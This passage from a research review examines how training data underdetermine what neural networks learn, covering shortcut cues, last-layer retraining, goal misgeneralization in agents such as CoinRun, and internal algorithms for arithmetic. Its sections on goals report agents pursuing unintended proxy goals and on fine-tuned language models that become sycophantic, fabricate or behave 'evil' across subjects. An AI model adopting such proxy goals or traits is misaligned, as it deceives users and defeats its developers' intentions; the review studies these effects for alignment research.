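Teney and colleagues found a closer match to the problem when they studied a network that classified tissue images from several hospitals as tumour or normal. They kept the trained network fixed and retrained only its final classifier, 12 versions at a time. Accuracy at new hospitals varied widely among the versions and did not correlate with the validation score. The best versions averaged 82.5 per cent there, compared with 68.4 per cent for ordinary training. The fixed part of the network had therefore already extracted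 useful information that the usual classifier did not use.

Teney and colleagues picked those best versions using labelled images from the new hospitals, which a developer might not have. They found that fewer than 1,000 such images would have been enough, because accuracy on that small sample tracked accuracy on the rest almost perfectly.

They conclude that, without further assumptions, a validation score is not a reliable way to choose a model for use out of distribution. The score is still useful when the better rule also predicts better in distribution. In Shah and colleagues' data with a noisy simple cue, for example, it would have identified a network that used the banded numbers, if training had ever produced one. When several rules predict equally well in distribution, the score can't distinguish between them, and when a shortcut predicts better, as with surgical ink on skin photographs,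 choosing by score selects the wrong model.

### What the data fix and what training fixes

The quantity $U(r,Q)$, the greatest disagreement on $Q$ between two well-fitting rules, takes no account of how likely training is to reach either rule. For that, let $f_s$ be the network that a given training process produces with random seed $s$. The process includes the architecture, the method of adjusting the weights and any pretraining, as well as the data. Two runs with independently chosen seeds disagree at the rate

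$$V(Q) = \Pr_{s,s',\,x \sim Q}[f_s(x) \ne f_{s'}(x)]$$

Suppose $Q$ consists of pictures in which the digit indicates one label and the photograph indicates the other. Then $U$ is 1, because a perfect digit rule and a perfect photograph rule disagree on every picture. But $V$ should be close to zero, because the trained networks all follow the digit. The data therefore don't determine the capability, but the training process as a whole does. For the recurrent networks whose scores on questions ranged from 17 to 90 per cent, both $U$ and $V$ are large, so neither the data nor the rest of the training process determines the rule.

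A training process can even select a rule that the data are evidence against. In the experiment with the noisy simple number, the networks had a 5 per cent error on new examples, so any tolerance below 5 per cent would exclude them from $H_r$, the set of rules that fit the data well.

When several rules fit the training data, the rule a network learns can still be predictable. In these experiments, researchers could often predict it from how simple a cue was, how easily they could read the cue from an untrained network, or how quickly a network learned it when it was the only cue. The fact that several goals fit the data is therefore not enough to show that the learned goal will be arbitrary, and the same is true of skills. Researchers have since run similar experiments on agents with two possible goals. In most of the experiments described here, the predictable rule was the shortcut, so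 a predictable outcome is not necessarily a good one.

### From artificial data to ordinary training

Experimenters create these ties deliberately, so the results cannot show how often ties occur in ordinary data. MNLI, for example, contained some counterexamples to each of the simple heuristics. Experimenters also decide which cue is easier. Shah and colleagues suggest that spurious cues in real data tend to be simple, which would make simplicity bias harmful, but they assume this in their experiments rather than test it. The same bias helps when the intended rule is the simplest one that fits.

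Cues are harder to separate in ordinary data than in controlled experiments. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier researchers used partly artificial data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a "feature". Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks usually have several partly predictive features that interact, and that a learner may blend them instead of switching between them. The bird photographs suggest that availability still matters under more natural conditions, but the researchers still knew which two cues to compare.

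Remedies that work on artificial data may not work elsewhere. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) presents a training method that led networks to extract more information from the photographs in the digit-and-photograph task. In a more practical image test, groups of networks trained this way did no better than groups trained separately in the usual way. A different method that made the networks represent images differently from one another did help. In language modelling, neither that method nor three others clearly beat ordinary groups on out-of-distribution text.

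## The same kind of experiment applied to goals

Researchers have also built training tasks in which two goals fit equally well. The design is the same as in the digit-and-photograph task, but the systems mostly learn by reinforcement learning. A network acts in a simulated world and receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded actions more likely.

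### Moving the coin

The best-known example is CoinRun, a game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) put the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end of every training level. On test levels with the coin in a random place, the agent still dodged the enemies and crossed the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This happened with every random seed they used for training.

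"Reach the end" could mean "move right" or "get to the wall". The network had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest beside the wall and did not differ noticeably between pictures with and without a coin. But when the researchers let the agent walk through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases. Its actions fitted "move right" while its estimates fitted "get to the wall", so the two parts had learned different proxies (unintended goals that coincide with the intended one in training).

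Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Randomizing 2 per cent of levels made the agents miss the coin much less often, and randomizing more helped further. They also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident. Even the agents trained with no moved coins hit it slightly more often than that. However, Shah, Varma and colleagues (a different group from the one that stacked digits on photographs) replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward.

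The agent's skill seems to have generalized here while its goal did not, but moving a coin does little to test the skill of jumping over monsters. When Langosco and colleagues changed the image contrast instead, the skill failed. Shah and colleagues saw the same with an agent that had learned to follow a partner around a three-dimensional world. It competently followed a partner that took a bad route, but got stuck when its view was turned upside down. Whether the skill or the goal fails first depends on what the experimenter changes.

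A second environment shows that counterexamples don't always help. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training. The cheese was now often away from the exact corner, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The counterexamples in MNLI had a similarly weak effect on BERT.

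### Redundant shields and redundant questions

Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. A shield destroys one monster and earns nothing by itself. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples afterwards. In 25-step episodes, monsters are almost always present, so an agent that always prefers shields does well. When agents trained on these episodes were tested in 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, and so collected fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes removed nearly all of the difference.

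The short episodes contained some evidence for the intended goal, since the agents ate some apples and were never rewarded for collecting a shield. The agents' behavior fell between the two goals, and they collected fewer shields than an agent pursuing only shields would.

Their other example uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. The prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which the computer asked for the values of two unknowns in an expression such as $x + y - 3$ and then gave the answer. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user responded. The sample dialogues fitted both "ask about whatever is unknown" and "ask at least one question first", although the prompt's instructions favoured the first.

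This failure can reasonably be described as a wrong goal rather than a missing ability to tell numbers from unknowns. Given $-1 + g$, Gopher asked about $g$ and not about 1, so it apparently could tell them apart. Shah and colleagues apply the same description much more widely, and count a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs as having the goal of detecting rulers. By that usage, many of the shortcuts described so far are already examples of goal misgeneralization, so some of the same cases would fall on both sides of a comparison between goals and skills.

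They also point out that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure. Such examples prove that goal misgeneralization happens, but they don't measure how often.

### How rare the counterexamples can be

Langosco and colleagues did not test any share of moved coins between zero and 2 per cent. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) included much smaller shares in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using three mazes of their own. In the first, a mouse seeks cheese that is usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels in the third maze have few keys and many chests, so collecting every key is sensible, but the test levels have many keys and few chests. Across the experiments, the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from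 an alternative, such as going to the corner, ranged from 0.001 to 10 per cent.

With ordinary training, the mouse pursued the wrong goal in the corner and keys mazes until the share reached about 10 per cent. In the dish maze, a share of 1 per cent was enough to prevent this.

Simple arithmetic explains why a small share can fail. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that a share $\alpha$ of the levels distinguishes the proxy from the true goal. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these, so its average shortfall against the best policy is at most

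$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha\cdot 1 = \alpha$$

If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, it can return the proxy policy whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. The same argument applies to rules that aren't goals. It explains why models trained on MNLI kept the word-overlap heuristic despite the counterexamples in the data.

The required share also depends on how training uses the data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods that search for levels with high regret, where the agent earns much less than it could, and train on those more often. In the corner maze, all of these methods succeeded when 1 per cent of levels were disambiguating. The strongest method, which could edit levels and used the best achievable score on each, succeeded in all three mazes at every share above zero. In the keys maze, a version that estimated the best score from past attempts did worse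 than ordinary training. The approach resembles the reweighting that improved BERT's score on HANS, and it requires a correct reward on the rare disambiguating levels.

Some repairs may not need new rewards. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to collect moved coins after further training on such levels with no reward information. Lee and colleagues' method, by contrast, still needed a few labels.

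### What the seed changes

The CoinRun agents behaved consistently across seeds, much as all 100 copies of BERT failed on the passive sentences. Goals can also vary from run to run, as BERT's handling of swapped nouns did. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape.

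Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, simplified the maze so that they could train over 1,000 agents. They trained 100 of them on the yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested each on 1,000 levels. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others the gem, and nearly all still moved efficiently. (A trained agent normally needed about four steps to reach an object, and a random one 96.)

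The explanation is that computers store yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either channel, but an agent that uses only the red channel can't see a green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that much of the apparent choice between colour and shape comes from an arbitrary choice of channel. On plain black backgrounds, though, an agent's preference between red and green lines predicted only 56 per cent of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line. The channel explanation also makes it less obvious that the agents differ in their goals, since some may differ only in what they can perceive.

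Competence also varied with the seed. Some agents got lost when the line was blue, and one of the 512 agents trained on a white line did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in a single pure colour. A different agent was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. A developer who trained ten agents would probably never see such a case.

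Training history matters as well as the seed. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek one coloured shape, or one and then another, and offered them 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, the opposite of the result in the earlier maze. The agents' preferences were fairly coherent, although nothing in training rewarded consistency. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted, for 90 per cent of the other pairs, which object an agent would choose more often.

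The values an agent learned in the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued the second goal's new feature less than it would have otherwise. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training sequence with a simple model that tracks a few changing quantities. Each of the 108 agents had a different training history, so the experiment doesn't show whether the random seed also affects what an agent values. But the results suggest that earlier training can bias which goal an agent learns later, as pretraining can bias which rules of grammar a model learns.

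### Values and traits in language models

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) came closest to applying the digit-and-photograph design to values in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They showed a language model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user who always chose, for example, an AI agent that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that is fair and speaks informally. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose an agent that avoids harm but speaks informally or one that is fair but speaks formally. Nine models predicted the option that matched the user's value 30 per cent of the time on average, and none reached the 50 per cent expected from random choice. Larger models did slightly worse, and an explicit instruction to generalize the value helped only a little.

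The experiment measures a model's skill at inferring someone else's values, not what the model itself pursues. Like Gopher's questions, it also uses examples in the prompt and doesn't change the weights. This matters because *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that models often generalize more flexibly from information in a prompt than from fine-tuning on the same information.

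For fine-tuning, the closest evidence is emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The examples fit both a narrow rule (write bad code) and a broad one (behave badly). *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on one subject to be sycophantic, to make things up or to be "evil" also showed the trait on other subjects, though the evil trait carried over much more weakly. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that a trait's frequency in one domain is often a good guide to its frequency in another, across models and training settings.

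*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) looked for different outcomes from the same data. It varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task and found no strong run that fitted the examples as well but behaved better in general. That suggests the data did not determine the broad trait and the rest of the training process did, as with the networks that always chose the digit. The experiment covered only one task, though, and changing the schedule is different from changing the random seed. Activity inside the model before fine-tuning also helped to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, much as measurements on an untrained image network predicted which cue it would favour.

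In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to erase the misalignment, but this effect depended on a superficial property of the data. When the experimenters evened out that property and kept the meaning the same, further training could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) similarly reports large drops in misalignment from recasting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content. A model that seems to have acquired a new goal may partly be responding to format.

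The measurements are unreliable. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that reported rates of misalignment depend on a small set of questions, the judge and the cut-offs, and that the usual tests can fail to distinguish misalignment from lost capability. Anyone comparing the repair of goals with the repair of skills has to separate misalignment from lost capability first.

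### Repairing goals and repairing skills

The table shows the share of training examples that contradicted the unintended rule in several of these experiments. Half of the 30,000 HANS pairs added to BERT's training data contradicted the rule.

| Task | Share (per cent) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, HANS pairs added to MNLI | 3.5 | almost no errors on HANS |
| CoinRun | 2 | far fewer missed coins |
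| Cheese on a dish | 1 | intended goal |
| Cheese in the corner | about 10 | intended goal |
| Keys and chests | about 10 | intended goal |

On these figures, goals look neither consistently harder nor consistently easier to repair. The figures don't establish that CoinRun needed less repair than HANS, because McCoy and colleagues added one fixed quantity of sentences without looking for the smallest that would work, and 2 per cent was the smallest share above zero that Langosco and colleagues tried. The HANS pairs also had to correct three heuristics at once, while the moved coins had to correct only one proxy.

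The learners also differed, since BERT was pretrained and the CoinRun agent learned everything from the game. BERT received a label for each sentence pair, while the agent received a reward only when it reached the coin. Each level also gave the agent many actions to learn from, so a level and a sentence pair aren't equivalent units of training data. The outcome measures differ as well, because a HANS score counts wrong answers and the CoinRun measure counts agents that miss the coin but still reach the end.

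Transfer is mixed for both goals and capabilities. In the CoinRun replication, agents that had seen coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. The maze agents learned little from cheese that moved only a short distance. What BERT had learned carried over to "probably" and "certainly", but it learned the wrong rule about passives. All the coin tests vary only the coin's position, so an agent that passes them might still ignore a coin of a different colour.

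Training runs can differ widely or hardly at all, both in goals (the maze and CoinRun agents) and in skills (BERT on swapped nouns and on passives). Shah and colleagues trained ten seeds for each episode length in the monster game but discarded the best and the worst before testing. This makes the average more stable but removes the runs that would show how widely the outcomes vary.

### A matched comparison

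None of these experiments varies a goal and a skill in the same system under the same conditions, so they don't show whether goals are harder than skills to specify with training data.

CoinRun could provide a fair test. Suppose that in training the coin is always at the end of the level, and that the deadly monsters, which kill with their spikes, are always red, while the harmless ones are smooth and blue. An agent might learn the wrong goal (reach the end) or a faulty skill (avoid whatever is red). The experimenters could add levels that separate the coin from the end, or spikes from the colour red, and vary their share of the training levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent. They could train perhaps 100 agents with different random seeds at each share.

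The two ambiguities would have to match in other respects. The unintended rule should be easier to learn than the intended one by about the same amount in both cases, which the experimenters could check by training agents on one cue at a time. Mistakes should reduce the reward by the same amount. The final tests should include kinds of level that the repairs didn't cover, such as levels with coins of a new colour and levels with spiky monsters of a new shape, to see whether either repair transfers.

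Soares's argument concerns systems with much broader training, so the experiment should also vary the number of different tasks, $n$. Let $\alpha^*_{\text{goal}}(n)$ and $\alpha^*_{\text{skill}}(n)$ be the smallest shares of disambiguating levels that produce the intended goal and the intended skill in, say, 95 per cent of runs. His premise that many tasks teach the same general competence suggests that

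$$\frac{\alpha^*_{\text{goal}}(n)}{\alpha^*_{\text{skill}}(n)}$$

should grow with $n$. A flat ratio would count against him, at least over the range tested. A rising one would support him, but only on a difference of degree, because some share of examples would still have fixed the goal.

A version of this experiment for language models could test a trait and a skill, using fine-tuning data for each that a narrower or shallower rule would fit equally well. Both sets of examples would need the same format, because changing the format alone can alter how far misalignment spreads.

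## What networks contain inside: unused skills and differing algorithms

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks' answers. But two networks can compute the same answers with different algorithms, and a network that answers wrongly may still contain most of what it needs to answer correctly. Researchers look inside networks in three main ways.

Hermann and colleagues trained a probe (a small classifier, usually linear) to identify shapes from the activity of texture-biased networks. The probe's success shows that the networks contain information about shape, but not that they use it.

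Retraining the last layer, as Teney and colleagues did with tissue images, goes a step further. An image classifier typically turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called features, and its last layer adds them up using weights $w$ and a constant $b$:

$$z(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$$

Researchers keep $\phi$ fixed and learn new values of $w$ and $b$ from new examples. The calculation is the same as for a linear probe, but its output replaces the network's answer. If this works, it shows that a small change is enough to make the network behave differently.

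Researchers trace a computation by interfering with the network while it processes an input. They switch off some neurons, or replace their activity with what was recorded on another input. If the network's answer changes, those neurons contribute to it, at least on the inputs tested. The researchers may still be wrong about what the neurons do.

### Birds on the wrong background

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, applied the second method to Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto photographs of water or land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird against the wrong background. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then on these images averaged 98.1 per cent accuracy, but only 74.9 per cent on its worst combination of bird and background.

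The researchers then retrained the last layer on about 500 images in which all four combinations were equally common, and accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9 per cent. These images were too few to teach a network to recognize birds from scratch. When the researchers trained every layer on them from random weights, accuracy on the worst combination was 35.6 per cent.

Average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, because the background helps classify images like those in the training set. The original last layer would therefore have scored higher on an in-distribution test.

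The original network had not ignored the birds. Its score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone:

$$z(x) \approx z_{\text{bird}} + z_{\text{background}}$$

The network made mistakes when the background influenced its output more than the bird did. In another set of runs, the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, and accuracy on the worst group rose from 73.8 to 93.7 per cent without retraining.

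It is less clear that the Waterbirds images taught the network about birds. The table shows percentage accuracy on the worst combination for networks with different training histories.

| Training before the last layer was replaced | Original last layer | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds without mismatched backgrounds | 31.9 | 89.9 |
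| Waterbirds only | 6.9 | 53.9 |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7 |

Most of the skill evidently came from ImageNet, perhaps because Waterbirds is too small to teach it. CelebA is a larger set of photographs of faces, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the spurious cue was gender. On CelebA, a network without ImageNet training improved from 39.8 to 85.0 per cent on its worst group, so it had learned much of the relevant skill from the biased data.

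Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks on the pictures that combine a digit with a car or truck. When the digit always matched the label in training, retraining the last layer did little to help the network tell cars from trucks. Its accuracy was about the same as that of a network trained only on digits before its last layer was retrained, which reached 61.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. When the digit was wrong in 1 or 5 per cent of training images, retraining the last layer worked almost as well as training a network on the vehicles alone. A few disambiguating examples can therefore help a network develop a skill.

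In the same control, features from a network trained only on digits were enough to distinguish coats from dresses with 92.1 per cent accuracy. Successful retraining on a task therefore does not show that the network originally learned its features for that task.

The method does not always work so well. Retraining only the last layer on painted photographs raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent, far less than training the whole network on them had. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing groups but remains susceptible to spurious cues.

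### Adding numbers on a clock

Networks can also give the same answers by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so $10 + 3 = 1$ modulo 12. The networks added modulo 59.

Many of the networks represented the numbers as points on a circle. Some then used what Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm, which adds angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The two angles add up to 390 degrees, one full turn plus 30, which is the position of 1.

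Other networks used the "pizza" algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies 15 degrees past 12, and doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. The midpoint between 5 and 8 lies at 195 degrees, which doubles to 390, the same position as 30. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which thin slice of the pizza it is in.

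Each algorithm gives every possible answer $c$ a score, and the network picks the highest. With $p$ numbers on the circle and $\omega = 2\pi/p$, the scores are

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)$$

The additional factor in the pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It makes the algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

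| Sum (modulo 12) | Right answer | Its clock score | Its pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The midpoint is the centre for both 10 + 4 and 9 + 3, so the pizza algorithm cannot distinguish the two sums. The trained networks avoided this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle were closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent, while a clock network reduced in the same way still scored 100 per cent.

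The architecture largely determined which algorithm a network learned. The clock algorithm has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible, whereas the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. As Zhong and colleagues gradually turned up the attention, networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock. Other solutions were also possible. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in clean circles.

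This is weak evidence that training data leave capabilities open. There are only 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, and two networks that answer all of them correctly give the same answer on every input, even if their algorithms differ. The data determine the skill but not the algorithm, which matters only if something disturbs the network, such as the removal of circles.

### One algorithm or several

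McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to reconstruct a number from its remainders. For $50 + 51$ modulo 91, for example, the sum is 101, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The numbers below 91 that leave 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on. Those that leave 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the answer is 10.

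This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with approximate groups. Each neuron responds when the answer is in one stretch of its circle, which leaves many candidates. Neurons that use other circles leave different candidates, and when the network adds up their contributions, the right answer gets the highest score.

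McCracken and colleagues support this with a proof and with experiments on many networks of one to four layers. The proof implies that the number of different circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained clocks and pizzas followed that pattern. Replacing the first layer's activity with simple sine waves usually left accuracy unchanged. One simple kind of network used far more circles, roughly half the modulus, and the researchers say they do not know why.

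The two papers mostly disagree about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare clocks and pizzas to two programs that search a network in the same order but store their lists differently. The comparison is reasonable for someone who wants a general theory of what networks learn. But the shared description omits the difference that made a pizza network fail and a clock network succeed when each had only three circles, so it shows less convergence than an engineer might want.

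### Arithmetic by partial rules

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and no text contains every possible sum. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how four models, including Llama 3 8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the model's answer shifted. A few attention heads carried the numbers to the end of the prompt, where later layers produced the answer. The components they identified accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance, by a measure based on the score of the correct answer.

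About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough in the later layers. Most of these neurons followed simple patterns. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range, including the correct answer, 158. Others responded when, for example, the first number was even. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91 per cent of the important neurons to such patterns and call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

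They checked this by switching neurons off. On prompts that fit a pattern, switching off all of its neurons lowered accuracy from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. Switching off neurons from several patterns that applied to the same prompt lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number from patterns that didn't apply.

Like the modular-addition networks, a bag of heuristics adds up evidence from parts that each leave many answers open. But the parts of those networks cover the whole circle evenly, whereas the language model's rules have gaps. Some neurons stayed inactive on prompts that fitted their pattern. When the model gave a wrong answer, it usually had enough relevant neurons, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker than when it answered correctly. A neuron that responds to results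 between 150 and 180 would also probably not help much with sums in the thousands, though the experiment did not test such sums.

These findings support the view that ordinary text doesn't determine which method a model learns for arithmetic. A general procedure and a large collection of partial rules can both fit most of the sums in the training text but give different answers to unusual ones. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the rules replaced an earlier mechanism. In Pythia, whose developers published copies from throughout training, the rules accumulated gradually and already produced most of the correct answers at the earliest stage where the model was good at arithmetic.

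The researchers chose the patterns by looking at neurons, so they could have missed structure that people do not easily recognize. All four models read numbers in chunks of several digits, which makes the school method of adding digit by digit hard to apply. A model that reads single digits might learn something closer to that method.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

If prediction errors correct false beliefs, as Yudkowsky argues, a system that predicts very well should have an accurate model of whatever produces its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by simulating many solar systems with Newton's laws and training a transformer to predict where the planets would be next. The transformer predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen.

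They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its path. If the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough for it to work out the rest. But it predicted the forces poorly, and the formula that best described its predictions did not resemble Newton's law of gravity. The formula also changed with the set of solar systems used.

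Kepler used ellipses to predict the planets' paths decades before Newton explained them with forces. Similarly, calculating forces won't improve a network's orbit predictions if a geometric rule gives the same positions.

Some of the missing knowledge may also be difficult to extract from the data. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a small planet's orbit hardly depends on its mass, so the size of the force is hard to infer from its path. This could distort a formula fitted across many planets, but it less easily explains why the forces were wrong along a single planet's path, where the mass never changes.

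Vafa and colleagues also propose a more general test. Suppose that two different sequences of moves in the board game Othello lead to the same position. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, train the model on a few labelled sequences and see how it labels the rest. If $\phi(x)$ is the position reached by sequence $x$, and $\hat m(x)$ is the model's label, they measure

$$R = \Pr[\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')]$$

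$$D = \Pr[\hat m(x) \ne \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')]$$

averaged over many random labellings. A model that labels everything 0 has a perfect $R$ but a $D$ of zero, so both are needed. The Othello models tended to generalize according to which moves were legal next and not according to the position itself. Legal next moves are exactly what they had been trained to predict.

Earlier researchers had used probes to read the Othello board from such models. Vafa and colleagues reply that several descriptions of the board may be readable at once, and that an ordinary probe cannot show which one the model uses. Their own test, by contrast, may miss knowledge the model has, because further training might not draw on it. A poor result is therefore stronger evidence about how the model learns new tasks than about everything it contains.

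The test resembles last-layer retraining, since both adapt a network with a few examples and observe what it does on other inputs. The bird network adapted correctly, but the orbit network did not. One likely reason is that training on ImageNet had already rewarded networks for telling animals apart, while nothing in the orbit data rewarded calculating force.

### Do networks come to represent the world alike?

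Huh and colleagues proposed a more optimistic view in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis, under which increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world despite differences in architecture, training data and type of input. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes supporting results in which more capable models represented the same inputs more similarly. If the hypothesis is right, it supports Soares's premise that many kinds of training lead to the same competence.

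Much depends on how researchers measure similarity. One common measure takes an input $x$ and finds the $k$ other inputs that each network represents as most similar to it. If these sets are $N_A(x)$ and $N_B(x)$, the overlap is

$$\frac{|N_A(x) \cap N_B(x)|}{k}$$

averaged over many inputs. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment, compare the overall arrangement of all the inputs at once.

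Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that deeper and wider networks can get higher similarity scores merely because of their size. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly rearranged data, the apparent convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared. Networks still overlapped substantially in which inputs they placed near each other, but not in the distances between those inputs.

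That correction is disputed. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers and keep the best match. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting for this selection can remove the trend in the overall measure, so they consider overall convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between performance and similarity appears only in the neighbour-based measure, and that researchers disagree about what the networks are supposed to converge to.

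Similarity can also come from architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, reports that untrained models with random weights were more alike than trained ones. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection to inferring a single underlying reality from models' convergence, because the models may share a statistical summary of similar data, including its accidental correlations.

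Even if networks converged on identical internal features, they could still behave differently. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the last layer of their bird classifier and left every earlier feature unchanged, so the old and new networks would have scored as identical on any similarity measure applied to those features. Yet the new network made far fewer mistakes on birds shown against mismatched backgrounds.

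### More determined or less

Training data seem to determine some components of a capability more fully than networks' behaviour suggests. Networks that rely on backgrounds can still contain good features for recognizing birds or hair colour, and many different networks represent neighbouring inputs as similar. Under one definition, a network has a capability if a little further training would bring it out. By that definition, biased data leave less undetermined than test scores suggest.

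A network's behavior on new inputs still looks just as underdetermined. The bird classifier's original last layer gave wrong answers, the language model's partial rules did not cover every case, and the network trained on orbits predicted them accurately without learning Newton's law. The orbit result is the strongest evidence against the claim that reality corrects errors of competence, because the simulated planets obeyed one simple law and the network had ample opportunity to learn it.

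The bird result also complicates Soares's contrast between competence and the objective as a "free parameter". The bird classifier's features already contained much of its competence, and a small set of weights determined whether it relied on the bird or the background. Those weights are part of a skill, but they could be changed independently of the rest as easily as Soares's argument supposes a goal can be.

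## Shortcuts in deployed systems and large language models

In the controlled experiments, researchers knew which rules fitted the training data because they had built the data themselves. Developers of real systems don't have this knowledge, so they often discover a shortcut only after a system fails in a new setting.

### A pneumonia test that depended on the hospital

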